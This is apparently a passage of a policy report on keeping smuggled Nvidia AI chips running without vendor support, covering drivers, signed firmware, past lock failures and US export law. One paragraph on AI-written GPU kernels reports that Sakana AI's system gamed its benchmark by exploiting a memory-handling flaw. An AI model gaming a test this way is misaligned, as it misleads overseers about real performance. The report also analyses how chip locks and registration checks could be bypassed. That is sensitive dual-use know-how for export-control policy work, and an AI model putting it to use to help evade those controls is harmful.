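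In the earlier invented example, the smuggler's customer would buy unless the missing services were worth more than 40 out of 100. Three years of repairs at the higher rate cost him about 11, and downtime might cost another 7. The total of about 18 is well below 40, so losing the warranty alone would not stop him from buying.

The calculation is different for an owner with a single NVL72 rack, because a fault in the backplane may stop all 72 chips. A spare rack would cost about $3.1 million at the price Patel and Nishball give for large buyers. If such faults stopped the rack for 12 weeks a year, the owner would lose 23% of its output.

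Engineers' help with large clusters is the hardest item to price. Salpekar and colleagues describe 37 interruptions from numerical errors, in which a machine silently produces wrong results. They traced all 37 to seven servers, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. In the same job, a growing number of storage drives failed because of a firmware bug, which physical repair would not fix.

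Meta tracked down faults with tools its own engineers had written. A large Chinese technology company could presumably do the same, and could hire people who have worked on such clusters elsewhere. One of the firms linked to the Shanghai data centre has advertised for engineers to work on H100s and H200s. A small company with a few smuggled servers could not afford such a team, but its cluster would also be much simpler to maintain.

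### When Western suppliers left Russia

Russia since 2022 is a larger test of what happens when vendors stop supporting equipment that customers already own. After the invasion of Ukraine, Microsoft, Oracle and SAP stopped new sales in Russia, the network equipment makers Ericsson and Nokia wound down their business there, and Airbus and Boeing stopped supplying parts and technical help to Russian airlines.

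Most of the installed equipment kept working. Companies kept using software that ran on their own servers, although they lost official support and had to find updates elsewhere or do without. Phone networks stayed up while operators drew on stocks of spare parts. Cloud software was more vulnerable, because the supplier runs it on its own computers and can close a customer's account. Like software on a company's own server, a smuggled chip can keep working without official support, unless Nvidia builds in a licence that the owner has to keep renewing.

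The Russian airlines also kept flying. They took parts from grounded aircraft and bought others through intermediaries in third countries. The government encouraged these purchases by legalising imports made without the manufacturer's consent. The newest aircraft were the hardest to keep in service. S7, a large airline, had to ground many of its latest Airbus jets because it could not get their Pratt & Whitney engines overhauled, but it could keep older models flying.

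This is a fairly good guide to smuggled chips. H100s resemble the older jets, because many units can be stripped for parts and many people know how to repair them. An NVL72 is more like the new engine. AI chips should be easier to keep running than aircraft in one respect, because a failed GPU stops a computing job but endangers nobody, so its owner can accept an imperfect repair. But Russian airlines had bought their aircraft legally and had manuals, maintenance records and trained mechanics, while the buyer of a smuggled rack may have none of these.

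### ASML's machines in China

The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. It has never had permission to sell its most advanced type, EUV, to China, but Chinese chip factories own many of its older DUV machines. In October 2022, new American rules restricted how Americans could help advanced chip factories in China, and ASML told its US staff to stop serving customers there. The Dutch government has since tightened its own licensing of the more advanced DUV machines.

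Chinese factories kept running. SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer, used DUV equipment to make the advanced processor in a Huawei phone that went on sale in August 2023. However, ASML's other employees had continued to service many machines in China. The case therefore shows that factories can cope with partial limits on servicing, but it is weak evidence of how they would manage if ASML withdrew completely.

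A complete withdrawal of vendor support would probably hurt a chip factory more than the owner of smuggled GPUs. A lithography machine needs frequent adjustment to stay accurate to within a few nanometres, and some of its parts, such as the lenses, come from a single supplier. A factory has relatively few of these machines, so it cannot easily strip one to repair another, and when one stops, every wafer that needs it has to wait. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, the chips are nearly identical, so if one breaks, the others can take over its work.

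## Can open drivers and rival software replace the vendor's?

No software from outside Nvidia yet replaces everything an Nvidia chip needs for AI work. Outside programmers have written kernel drivers, and a few projects can run a language model without CUDA, but all of these still load firmware that only Nvidia can sign. An owner cut off by Nvidia would do better to use copies of Nvidia's own releases.

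Some alternatives keep an existing Nvidia chip useful without CUDA, while others move the work to another company's chip. If the customer in Shenzhen could run his Blackwell chips on independent software, Nvidia's control of its downloads would give it little leverage over him. Software that runs CUDA programs on an AMD chip doesn't help him run the chips he already has, though it might persuade him to buy AMD next time.

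### The kernel driver

The kernel driver is the easiest part to replace because Nvidia publishes its source code with every release. According to Nvidia's documentation, the user-space half of the driver behaves identically with the open and closed versions of the kernel driver. If Nvidia stopped publishing new versions, it could not take back the old ones, and anyone who kept a copy could adapt it to new versions of Linux and fix some of its security holes.

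Nouveau, a driver developed by volunteers, comes with Linux. It already supports Hopper and Blackwell chips through Nvidia's GSP firmware, according to *NVIDIA Hopper & Blackwell GPU Support Moves Closer For Open-Source Nova Driver*, a Phoronix summary from June 2026. But CUDA doesn't run on Nouveau, because Nvidia's user-space driver works only with Nvidia's own kernel driver.

Engineers at Nvidia and the Linux company Red Hat are working on a successor called Nova. They presented it at a conference in Prague in October 2026, and IlSoftware.it's *NVIDIA vuole cambiare completamente i driver Linux* reports that Nova could start the firmware on every generation from Turing to Blackwell. CUDA support was still future work. Nova also has different interfaces from the existing driver, so Nvidia would have to adapt its user-space software. If Nvidia does this, every up-to-date copy of Linux will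 contain a kernel driver that can run CUDA, and Nvidia will have no practical way to withhold that driver from anyone.

A third project, Nvdriver, was only days old when Tom's Hardware wrote about it on 3 December 2026 in *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features*. The developer Eric Hartford wrote the driver with the help of AI. It replaces the kernel driver and leaves Nvidia's user-space software in place, so CUDA, cuDNN, NCCL and PyTorch should work unchanged, according to Gerke in *Mehr Leistung und weniger Einschränkungen*. Nvdriver also removes some limits that Nvidia's driver imposes on cheaper cards.

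On a server with eight V100s, Hartford measured 27% more memory bandwidth with Nvdriver than with Nvidia's driver. Gerke explains that most of the gain came from running the memory at a higher clock speed, and that the two drivers were about equal at the same speed. Hartford has since turned the higher speed off by default because it made some systems unstable. Users have run CUDA on an RTX 4090 gaming card but have reported crashes on other cards. Nvdriver is not yet suitable for an expensive cluster, but it suggests that a capable programmer with AI tools can now produce a working kernel driver fairly quickly.

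### Firmware that only Nvidia can sign

All these drivers depend on Nvidia when the chip starts. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the process on Hopper and Blackwell. A small security processor inside the GPU starts as soon as the power comes on, running code the manufacturer fixed in read-only memory. The driver waits for it to finish starting, then sends it the location of a firmware file in the computer's memory and the file's signature. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts that firmware, which then checks and starts the much larger GSP firmware.

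Ampere chips go through more stages, but their hardware also checks the first program's signature before that program checks the next, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*. An independent programmer can write software that sends the right messages, but can't produce a new firmware file that the chip will accept.

Blackwell chips need a GSP firmware file every time they start, because they work only with Nvidia's open kernel driver, which requires it. After seeing errors, Tianxiang asked on Nvidia's forum how to switch the firmware off (*rpcRmApiFree_GSP*) and was told that only the closed driver can run without it.

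The firmware also does much of what drivers used to do. To divide a GPU into virtual ones, for example, Nova instructs the firmware to create them, according to Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver*. The Linux news site LWN reported that Nouveau developer Dave Airlie said open drivers can finally run Nvidia's chips at full speed, but that the firmware has no stable interface and Nvidia hasn't documented many of its functions. Developers may therefore have to rework their driver when they move to a newer firmware release.

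Nvidia lets open drivers use its firmware. The firmware licence allows anyone to copy and redistribute it for use on open-source operating systems, as long as they leave it unmodified and include the licence. Users may run the firmware only on processors that Nvidia designed and that Nvidia sold or licensed, and may not reverse engineer it or translate it for another type of processor. With its 535 series of drivers, Nvidia also reworded the main driver licence to make redistribution and use by Nouveau more explicit, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Cleans Up GSP Firmware Binary License*.

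Nvidia could put stricter terms on future firmware, and the open drivers would then have no lawful source of new files. They could keep using the old files on the chips those files support.

### Running a model without libcuda

The user-space driver, libcuda, is harder to replace than the kernel driver because it is closed and nearly all AI software for Nvidia chips depends on it. In the forum thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, Nvidia recommends using its open kernel driver with its closed user-space software. It also describes its help to the volunteers as "pretty modest".

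The volunteers' main user-space driver is NVK, part of the Mesa graphics project. It lets Nvidia chips run programs that use Vulkan, an open standard for graphics and computing. Some AI programs can use Vulkan, including llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models. An owner could therefore run llama.cpp with NVK and Nouveau and need only firmware from Nvidia.

NVK would be a poor replacement for Nvidia's driver in a data centre. PyTorch's usual build for Nvidia chips, vLLM and SGLang all call CUDA, which NVK doesn't provide. NVK also has no equivalent of NCCL, which large models need to share their work among several GPUs. Ekstrand (2025), in *Mesa 25.2 brings new hardware support for Nouveau users*, announced support for Blackwell gaming cards and said that Hopper should work in theory, but most of the developers had no Hopper chip to test it on.

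Open-driver support for a new Nvidia generation can take up to a year after launch, according to Mesa's *NVK*, because the developers have to wait for hardware and for documentation from Nvidia. This delay is a particular problem because official updates tend to bring the largest gains while a chip is new.

NVK has also begun to run a little CUDA code. *Open-source Vulkan driver NVK gains experimental DLSS support* (James, 2026) reports that NVK can import ready-made CUDA binaries for DLSS, Nvidia's software for sharpening images in games, if they contain code compatible with the user's GPU. Running PyTorch would take far more, because it relies on hundreds of CUDA functions.

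tinygrad, a small open-source library for neural networks, comes closer to what an AI developer would want. Its runtime for Nvidia chips bypasses libcuda and sends commands straight to the kernel driver. It can also control some gaming cards with no Nvidia kernel driver at all, although it still has to load Nvidia's firmware. Unlike NVK with llama.cpp, tinygrad can train models as well as run them.

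To use tinygrad, a developer has to write the model for it or convert an existing one. A company that runs vLLM on CUDA cannot switch by replacing one file, and it would lose the routines that Nvidia and others have spent years tuning. Tinygrad's developers have also worked mostly on gaming cards and small machines. A lab with good engineers might get a few servers of H100s running this way, but a 72-chip rack would be a much bigger job.

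Whether independent software would help a smuggler's customer depends on its speed. In the earlier invented example, the customer paid 60 for a chip worth 100 with full support. If Nvidia somehow withheld libcuda completely, he would still buy as long as independent software gave him more than 60% of the chip's normal value. llama.cpp on a single chip might conceivably do that for a small company with a small model. For training a large model, today's independent software would almost certainly fall short.

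### Triton and TileLang

Triton is a Python-like programming language that lets developers write fast GPU routines without using CUDA directly. OpenAI released it in 2021, and PyTorch now generates Triton code when a user asks it to optimise a model. Triton also works on AMD's chips.

Triton replaces Nvidia's programming language and many of its libraries, but not its driver, so programs written in it are only partly "CUDA-free", as people sometimes call them. On an Nvidia chip, Triton produces PTX, Nvidia's intermediate form, which Nvidia's assembler turns into machine code. The program still needs libcuda, part of Nvidia's driver, to load and run that code.

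Replacement software can be very fast. In 2024, PyTorch's *CUDA-Free Inference for LLMs* reported that Llama 3 8B, using only Triton routines, ran on an H100 at 76–78% of the speed of the usual CUDA version. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues, 2025) covers attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others. It reports that expert tuning raised a generic Triton routine from 19.7% to 105.9% of the speed of the best existing routine. That result is for one routine, not a whole model.

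TileLang, which researchers at Peking University helped create, works in a similar way. The Chinese company DeepSeek published TileLang routines alongside CUDA ones when it released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in September 2025, which helped Huawei support the model quickly. On Nvidia chips, however, TileLang normally produces CUDA code and passes it to Nvidia's compiler.

An owner who already has some working version of the driver and compiler can use Triton or TileLang to write routines for a new model, or download other people's, without waiting for the next cuDNN release. An owner with no driver at all can't use either language on Nvidia chips.

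### Moving the work to AMD or Huawei

AMD's equivalent of CUDA is ROCm, and its programming interface, HIP, closely copies CUDA's. Many functions have the same name with a different prefix, so AMD's conversion tools can translate much of a CUDA program by replacing names. PyTorch has a ROCm version, and a typical PyTorch script needs few changes to run on it.

ZLUDA and SCALE let developers run CUDA programs on AMD GPUs without changing the source code. ZLUDA replaces libcuda and translates a program's compiled code as it runs. SCALE, a compiler from the British company Spectral Compute, turns CUDA source code directly into programs for AMD chips.

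Nvidia's *EULA* (2026) for CUDA forbids users to reverse engineer the output of its tools in order to translate it for another company's chips, which describes ZLUDA's method fairly closely. The clause doesn't seem to cover developers who convert their own source code to HIP or compile it with SCALE, because they are not translating the output of Nvidia's tools. The licence separately permits use of the toolkit only to develop applications for systems with Nvidia GPUs.

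Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* reported in 2024 that the clause appeared in the licence installed with CUDA 11.6 and later, but not with 11.4 or 11.5. According to the article, the likely targets were ZLUDA, to which Intel and AMD had contributed, and some Chinese makers of GPUs. The clause may help Nvidia keep customers from moving to rival chips, but it does not affect someone who runs an ordinary CUDA program on a smuggled Nvidia chip.

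HIP can also compile programs for Nvidia chips, but it does so by calling CUDA. It is therefore no way around a withheld driver.

Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would open-source CANN, its software for Ascend chips. Developers can use CANN through an add-on for PyTorch. CANN resembles CUDA much less than HIP does, so moving a CUDA program to CANN generally takes more work.

Huawei's Ascend chips have done better at running models than at training them. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, reported that each Ascend 910C generated 1,943 tokens a second with DeepSeek-R1 while keeping the wait for each token below 50 milliseconds. They claimed that this made better use of the chip's theoretical computing power than published results for Nvidia's H800. Huawei took part in the work, which used a system it had designed for the purpose.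 The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training.

AMD's software took a month to catch up with DeepSeek-V4 Pro. A buyer who can wait that long for each new model has less reason to pay for Nvidia's software.

These alternatives limit what Nvidia can demand from future customers. A neocloud that objects to registration can order AMD chips next year and convert its programs to run on them. But it would still have to pay for those chips, and its existing H100s would still need Nvidia's driver. AMD would also find it harder to impose its own tie, because it has published the source code of most of ROCm, including the user-space driver. Owners could keep building that software, though AMD's chips need signed firmware too.

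The table shows what each substitute still needs from Nvidia when it runs on an Nvidia chip.

| Substitute | What it replaces | What it still needs from Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's open kernel driver, Nvdriver | Closed kernel driver | Firmware, libcuda |
| Nouveau with NVK | Whole driver, for Vulkan programs only | Firmware |
| tinygrad's Nvidia runtime | libcuda, for tinygrad programs only | Firmware, and usually the kernel driver |
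| Triton, TileLang | CUDA language and some libraries | Firmware, whole driver, parts of the compiler |
| ZLUDA, SCALE, ROCm | Nvidia's chip and its driver | Does not keep an Nvidia chip running without CUDA |
| CANN | Nvidia's chip and its driver | Does not run on Nvidia chips |

### Can AI write the missing software?

If AI systems could write good GPU routines on demand, owners would need fewer updates from Nvidia's engineers. Programmers call these routines kernels, but they are unrelated to the kernel driver.

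Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) built *KernelBench*, a test of 250 tasks in which a model has to write a faster version of PyTorch code. The best models in early 2025 matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, got better results, also in early 2025, by letting models make many attempts and keeping the fastest correct one, for an average speed-up of about 1.8 times. A year later, researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported in *CUDA Agent* (2026) that their system had beaten PyTorch's optimising compiler on 92% of the hardest tasks and on all the easier ones.

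Several headline results in this field have turned out to be wrong. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had made routines run 10 to 100 times faster. Users who checked the code found that one supposedly fast routine was about three times slower than the original. Sakana admitted that its system had cheated by exploiting a flaw in how the test handled memory. *CUDA-L1* (2025), from the company DeepReinforce, first claimed an average speed-up of 17.7 times on KernelBench. A later version lowered that to 3.12, with a median of 1.42.

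The choice of baseline can also make AI-written routines look better than they are. Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang (2025), in *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn't Mean to Publish (Yet)*, tested AI-generated routines on an Nvidia L40S. With 32-bit numbers, one of them normalised data at 484% of PyTorch's speed. But modern AI systems mostly use 16-bit or smaller numbers, for which Nvidia and others have tuned their routines much more carefully. At 16 bits, the AI-generated matrix multiplication ran at 52% of PyTorch's speed, and the attention routine at 9%.

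Models have improved much since then, so those figures are a poor guide to what the best systems can do at the end of 2026. The comparison is still useful because a data-centre owner cares far more about 16-bit attention and matrix multiplication than about most of KernelBench. An average speed-up on 250 tasks could hide poor results on the few routines that take up most of the running time.

Even perfect AI-written CUDA routines would need Nvidia's compiler and driver. But they would help a customer in Shenzhen who had an old driver and wanted to run a new model with an unusual design. He could ask an AI system to write the missing routines for his version of CUDA. He would have less need for updates to Nvidia's libraries, although he would still need a driver that could run the chip.

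AI may also make it easier to leave Nvidia. In January 2026, a programmer reported on Reddit that Anthropic's Claude Code had converted a CUDA program to ROCm in about half an hour. That is encouraging for AMD, but basic conversion is relatively easy because HIP, ROCm's programming interface, resembles CUDA. Making the converted program fast is harder, because AMD's chips arrange their memory and divide up their work differently. Testing only whether the program runs doesn't show whether it runs fast.

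### Copies of official releases

The simplest alternative to downloading software from Nvidia's website is to get a copy from someone else. A copied driver runs CUDA, PyTorch and vLLM at full speed, which none of the independent projects can match, and installing it takes no unusual skill.

Much of this copying is lawful, because Nvidia wants its chips to work easily on Linux and its licences allow it. The CUDA licence lets people redistribute unmodified copies of the parts made only for Linux. It also lets developers ship libcuda with their own applications. Nvidia's driver licence of February 2025 lets anyone pass on the driver for use with open-source operating systems, provided the binary files are unmodified and the licence goes with them.

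Linux distributors redistribute Nvidia's software. openSUSE packages Nvidia's firmware for its users, and its *kernel-firmware-nvidia-gspx-G06.changes* lists two updates on a single day in October 2024. Debian keeps the CUDA toolkit in its own archive, together with Nvidia's *End User License Agreement*. Other organisations copy these archives to servers around the world, so there are many places to find an old release if Nvidia removes it.

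The customer in Shenzhen may have no right to use the copy. His chip probably meets the driver licence's condition that Nvidia sold it "directly or indirectly", but the licence also requires him to obey export laws. If he breaks Nvidia's terms, the licence ends automatically and he must destroy his copies. Nvidia can also end the CUDA licence if it decides to stop providing the toolkit in a particular country. But the files keep working after the licence ends, and Nvidia would have to find him before it could sue him.

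Nvidia could forbid redistribution of future driver releases. openSUSE and Debian would presumably comply, and the owner of an unregistered chip would have to get new drivers from a friend, a reseller or a file-sharing site. The chip would reject altered firmware, but it doesn't check libcuda, so a copy from a stranger could contain malicious code. The owner could reduce that risk by comparing copies from several sources or paying a reseller he trusted. Most updates would probably be delayed by days, which matters little even for a new chip.

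A driver is harder to copy when the chip is new. Suppose Nvidia gave the first driver for its next generation only to registered customers. Nobody would have an older copy that worked, and the open driver NVK might not support the chip for a year. The unregistered customer in Shenzhen would have to wait for a registered one to leak the driver. Nvidia might keep it secret for some time if it had only a few dozen early customers, especially if it marked each copy to trace leaks, but with thousands of customers somebody would probably leak it within weeks.

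A copy of the driver package includes the matching GSP firmware. Nvidia names each firmware file after a generation of chips, not a customer, and one file can serve several generations. An old copy therefore stays usable on the chips it supports, unless a chip's minimum version has gone up.

Copies are not enough if each chip needs something of its own, such as a firmware file made for that chip or a licence that expires. If Nvidia put the check for this in its kernel driver, anyone could delete it and rebuild the driver, because the source code is public. A check in libcuda would be harder to remove, but programs written for tinygrad would bypass it. A check in the signed firmware would apply to Nouveau, Nova, Nvdriver and tinygrad, because they all load that firmware.

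The customer in Shenzhen could still avoid such a check by keeping chip B on older firmware, so the check would work much better on chips that Nvidia shipped with older firmware already blocked.

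## How long have vendors' software locks on graphics chips lasted?

Nvidia's best-known software lock failed in under three weeks, while its firmware signature checks have lasted for years. A registration lock in firmware would rely on those checks but would give people a much stronger reason to attack them.

Nvidia has not put a registration lock on its AI accelerators, so the evidence comes from locks it built for other purposes, mostly on gaming cards.

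### The mining limiter

In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were competing with gamers for Nvidia's cards. Nvidia's post *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at about half speed. The card went on sale on 25 February, and Nvidia offered miners a separate line of processors. The limiter resembled a registration tie because Nvidia was reserving a chip's full value for the customers it preferred.

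Nvidia had described the limiter as a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*. By 16 March, bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) had reported that one of Nvidia's drivers restored the card's full speed. Nvidia said it had left internal development code in the driver by mistake. It removed the driver from its site, but people who had already downloaded it still had it. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* called the episode a real-world example of software security being only as strong as its weakest link.

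Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards in May 2021, and this second version lasted longer. Mining programs recovered 70–80% of some cards' full speed within weeks, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's anti-cryptomining GPUs have finally been 100% unlocked*, but recovering the remaining speed took nearly a year. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) dates the first claim of a full unlock, on some cards only, to 7 May 2022. A third version, on cards released in 2022, lasted a few months at most before NiceHash announced that it had recovered 90% of their speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

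Ethereum stopped using GPUs on 15 September 2022, and about a month later Nvidia removed the crypto-mining limiter on its RTX 30-series GPUs in an ordinary driver update. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) described the limiter as "mostly meaningless" by then.

The second version of Nvidia's mining limiter held out against a full unlock for almost 12 of the 16 months in which it had a purpose. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*, the full unlock raised an RTX 3080 Ti from 85–88 million hashes a second to 117 million, so the limiter had been blocking about a quarter of the card's output. The magazine guessed that the unlock would revive miners' interest in the cards, which would mean that the limiter had put some of them off. Some supposed unlocks were malware, a risk for anyone who relies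 on strangers to defeat a lock.

A registration check only has to identify the chip, whereas the limiter had to distinguish mining from other uses of a graphics card. Petrie therefore thinks offline licensing would probably be simpler to build. It would still depend on Nvidia never signing a release without the check.

### Virtual GPUs

Nvidia also restricted its virtual GPU software to certain data-centre and workstation cards. In 2021, hobbyists got it working on gaming cards.

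Nvidia still sells virtual GPU licences. A bank with thousands of virtual desktops has to satisfy auditors and wants technical support, so it will probably pay even if a student with a gaming card does not. A weak lock can therefore be enough for a vendor that mainly wants lawful companies to pay or register. It would do little to stop a smuggler's customer, who has no auditors and cannot get support from Nvidia.

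### Checks on signed firmware

Nvidia began checking signatures on its cards' firmware with the Maxwell generation, around 2014, partly to stop counterfeiters from passing off one card as another. A small security processor on the chip did the checking.

The first serious public failure came in November 2021, when Nvidia disclosed a flaw that could let a user run unauthorised code on one of the chip's internal controllers. Nvidia's *Security Notice* (2021) says the flaw affects Maxwell and the next three generations, Pascal, Volta and Turing. Volta includes the V100, so the flaw affected data-centre chips as well as gaming cards. Exploiting it required administrator rights, which limits the risk from outsiders but not from the owner of a smuggled chip, who already has those rights.

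Ampere, the generation that includes the A100, did not have the flaw. Nvidia started selling Ampere chips in 2020, before it disclosed the flaw.

In August 2023, hobbyists released software that let owners install genuine firmware from a different card, which Nvidia had blocked. It worked even on the RTX 4090, which was less than a year old, but one of the developers did not believe that altered firmware would work. On that card, the software got past the check that matched firmware to a model, which seems to have run on the owner's computer. The signature check, which runs on the chip, apparently still worked, although Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia vBIOS Modding Is Back After Signature Lock Broken* presents the release as the end of that check.

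If a vendor makes each firmware file specific to one chip but relies on the installation program to compare the chip's identity with the one in the file, the owner can probably get round the check. The chip has to make the comparison itself, as part of checking the signature.

The signature check also seems to have held on Hopper and Blackwell. The independent drivers for those chips still load Nvidia's firmware, about four years after the H100 came out. But this is weak evidence, because Nvidia lets the drivers' developers use its firmware, so they have had little reason to try to break the check. A smuggler who found a way to run altered firmware would also be unlikely to announce it.

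### The 2022 theft

A lock can also fail if someone steals the vendor's secrets. On 23 February 2022, Nvidia discovered that intruders had taken employees' passwords and some of its proprietary information, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2022). The intruders then began publishing what they had taken. SecurityWeek's *Credentials of 71,000 NVIDIA Employees Leaked Following Cyberattack* reported that the passwords were circulating among criminals.

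Lapsus$, the group responsible for the theft, threatened to publish a method for bypassing the mining limiter unless Nvidia met its demands. The group apparently never published the method, perhaps because police arrested several suspected members. Nvidia said it expected no disruption to its business, and the theft does not seem to have defeated any of its locks.

A thief who obtained Nvidia's firmware-signing key could do much more damage. Nvidia mentions "key revocation" in its description of the H100 NVL, so it could presumably issue an update that makes chips reject firmware signed with a stolen key, but only chips whose owners installed the update would be protected.

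### Why did some locks last longer?

The table puts the cases together. For the older signature checks, the time to failure depends on when each generation came out.

| Lock | Products | Where the check ran | Time until it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining limiter, February 2021 | Gaming cards | Driver, firmware and chip | Under three weeks, through Nvidia's mistake |
| Mining limiter, May 2021 | Gaming cards | Driver, firmware and chip | Weeks for a partial unlock, nearly a year for a full one |
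| Match between firmware and card model, RTX 4090 | Gaming cards | Apparently the owner's computer | Under a year |
| Firmware signatures, Maxwell to Turing | Gaming and data-centre chips | Chip | Three to seven years |
| Firmware signatures, Ampere and later | Gaming and data-centre chips | Chip | No known public failure |

Checks on the chip have lasted longer than checks that depend on software on the owner's computer. This is expected, because an owner can alter a program much more easily than a circuit. But the sample is small and comes almost entirely from one company.

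How long a lock lasts probably also depends on how much people gain by breaking it. Miners could earn money every day from a faster card, and companies competed to sell them software to unlock it. The people who wanted altered firmware were mostly enthusiasts after a higher power limit. If a registration lock in signed firmware stopped smuggled chips from working, an owner with 100 Blackwell chips would have $4 million of hardware at stake, so the lock may not last the three to seven years that the older checks did.

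One lock on phones has resisted people with a strong motive to break it. CNAS (2024) describes the Secure Enclave, a security module in Apple's iPhones and MacBooks, as highly reliable. But other parts of the iPhone have had security failures. In 2019, a researcher published a flaw in the permanent start-up code of several older iPhones, and Apple could not patch it on phones it had already sold. Hopper and Blackwell chips also start from code in read-only memory, so a similar flaw there would presumably last as long as the chips.

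### Breaking one chip or thousands

If it costs *F* to find a way round a lock and *p* to apply it to each chip, an owner of *N* chips pays *F*/*N* + *p* per chip. A flaw in software or firmware that every chip runs may be expensive to find, but *p* is close to zero. If finding one costs $1 million, that is about $420 per chip for the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian smuggling case, and $10 per chip for 100,000 chips. If somebody publishes the flaw, later users pay nothing to find it.

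An attack on the hardware, by contrast, requires someone to work on every chip. If the work costs $1,000 in labour and ruins one $40,000 chip in 20, it adds about $3,000 per chip however many chips there are, or about $7 million for 2,400 chips. Petrie therefore thinks designers should worry most about cheap attacks that work on thousands of chips.

But even $3,000 is under 8% of the assumed price. In the earlier invented example, the smuggler's customer pays 60 for a chip worth 100. If attacking the lock destroys a fraction *d* of his chips, each working chip costs him 60/(1 − *d*). Even if a locked chip is useless, the attack stops being worthwhile for him only when it destroys more than 40% of them. The repair shops in Shenzhen already do delicate work on H100s, and the two that spoke to Reuters could together handle 700 chips a month. If an attack needed similar skills and equipment,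 they could process 2,400 chips in under four months.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes making each chip much harder to unlock by scattering thousands of small security blocks across it. An attacker would have to defeat every block without damaging the processor. Each block would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The design is for future chips and would not protect those already in Shenzhen.

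How long a lock lasts also depends on whether the vendor can repair a flaw after somebody finds it. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) suggests a security module that would stop a chip from working unless its firmware was up to date, so owners would have to install each fix. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to build adequate hardware security.

Such a module would be a kill switch in Nvidia's terms. The company's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that kill switches create single points of failure. Nvidia has commercial reasons for saying so, but its own accidental driver release is a fair example of one mistake undoing the lock on a whole model of graphics chip.

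Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more pessimistic about repairs. They warn that insecure AI chips may need to be replaced, and expect that people will be able to get round on-chip checks until much more research is done. They want checks that would work against a government determined to cheat, which is a demanding standard.

### What would a broken lock be worth?

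If Nvidia sold a new chip with a registration check in its firmware and a customer in Shenzhen bypassed the check, the chip would work. But the customer would still have to find updates, repairs and advice, as owners of smuggled H100s do today.

An owner who bypassed a lock through a flaw in the GSP firmware would find updates harder to use, because a new driver might include firmware that fixes the flaw. He could keep the old driver and firmware, or wait for someone to find a way around the new version. Meanwhile, he would still get most of the software gains, which come from programs that run on top of the driver.

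Breaking a lock also does not get him a replacement board or help from Nvidia's engineers, but he had no access to either before, so he is no worse off.

The company in Singapore would lose more by breaking the lock. Jon Peddie Research's *Flasher plays dangerously with Nvidia cards* warns that altering a gaming card's firmware ends its warranty, and a server maker would probably treat an altered H100 the same way. If registration is only a small burden, the company has no good reason to risk its warranty and support contract to avoid it. A lock can therefore keep lawful owners registering even if smugglers defeat it within months.

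Altered firmware would also fail attestation, though a chip running a genuine but faulty Nvidia release could pass until Nvidia removed that release from its list of accepted firmware. An attacker would probably need the chip's secret key to make altered firmware pass. The customer in Shenzhen can ignore attestation, but a failed check would be a problem for a neocloud that had to account for its Blackwell chips in a BIS audit.

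## What does the law require or forbid, and who is harmed when patches are withheld?

US export law already forbids Nvidia from servicing a chip it knows was exported illegally. But from December 2027, EU law will require vendors to provide free security updates for chips newly sold in Europe. Nvidia could probably limit its engineers' help to registered chips without breaking either set of rules. Limiting security patches the same way would be much riskier legally, and some of the people harmed would have had no say in whether a chip was registered.

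### General Prohibition 10

The tenth general prohibition in the US Export Administration Regulations, set out in BIS's *Part 736*, forbids anyone to buy, sell, move, store, use "or otherwise service" an item covered by the regulations while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. The exceptions that allow some exports without a licence do not apply to this prohibition.

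Lichtenbaum (2025), a lawyer who formerly ran export administration at the Commerce Department, explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that something is true. Suppose the customer in Shenzhen calls Nvidia's support desk about chip B, and Nvidia's records show that the chip went to a Malaysian company with no licence to send it on. Nvidia would have to refuse. Nvidia has publicly promised not to service diverted chips, but the law largely requires this anyway once Nvidia knows about the diversion. The same rule applies to a server maker that recognises a smuggled machine's serial number.

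General Prohibition 10 contains nothing about registration. If the company in Singapore bought chip A lawfully and never registered it, the prohibition gives Nvidia no reason to refuse support.

### When is a driver update a service?

Repairing a circuit board is clearly a service, but General Prohibition 10 doesn't say whether sending someone a file is one. The nearest thing to an official answer is BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (May 2025), which warned that advanced chips from Chinese companies were probably made in violation of US rules because their design or manufacture relied on American technology. It named three of Huawei's Ascend chips, the 910B, 910C and 910D. The warning put the industry on notice, so a company that services an Ascend chip can hardly claim that it didn't suspect a violation.

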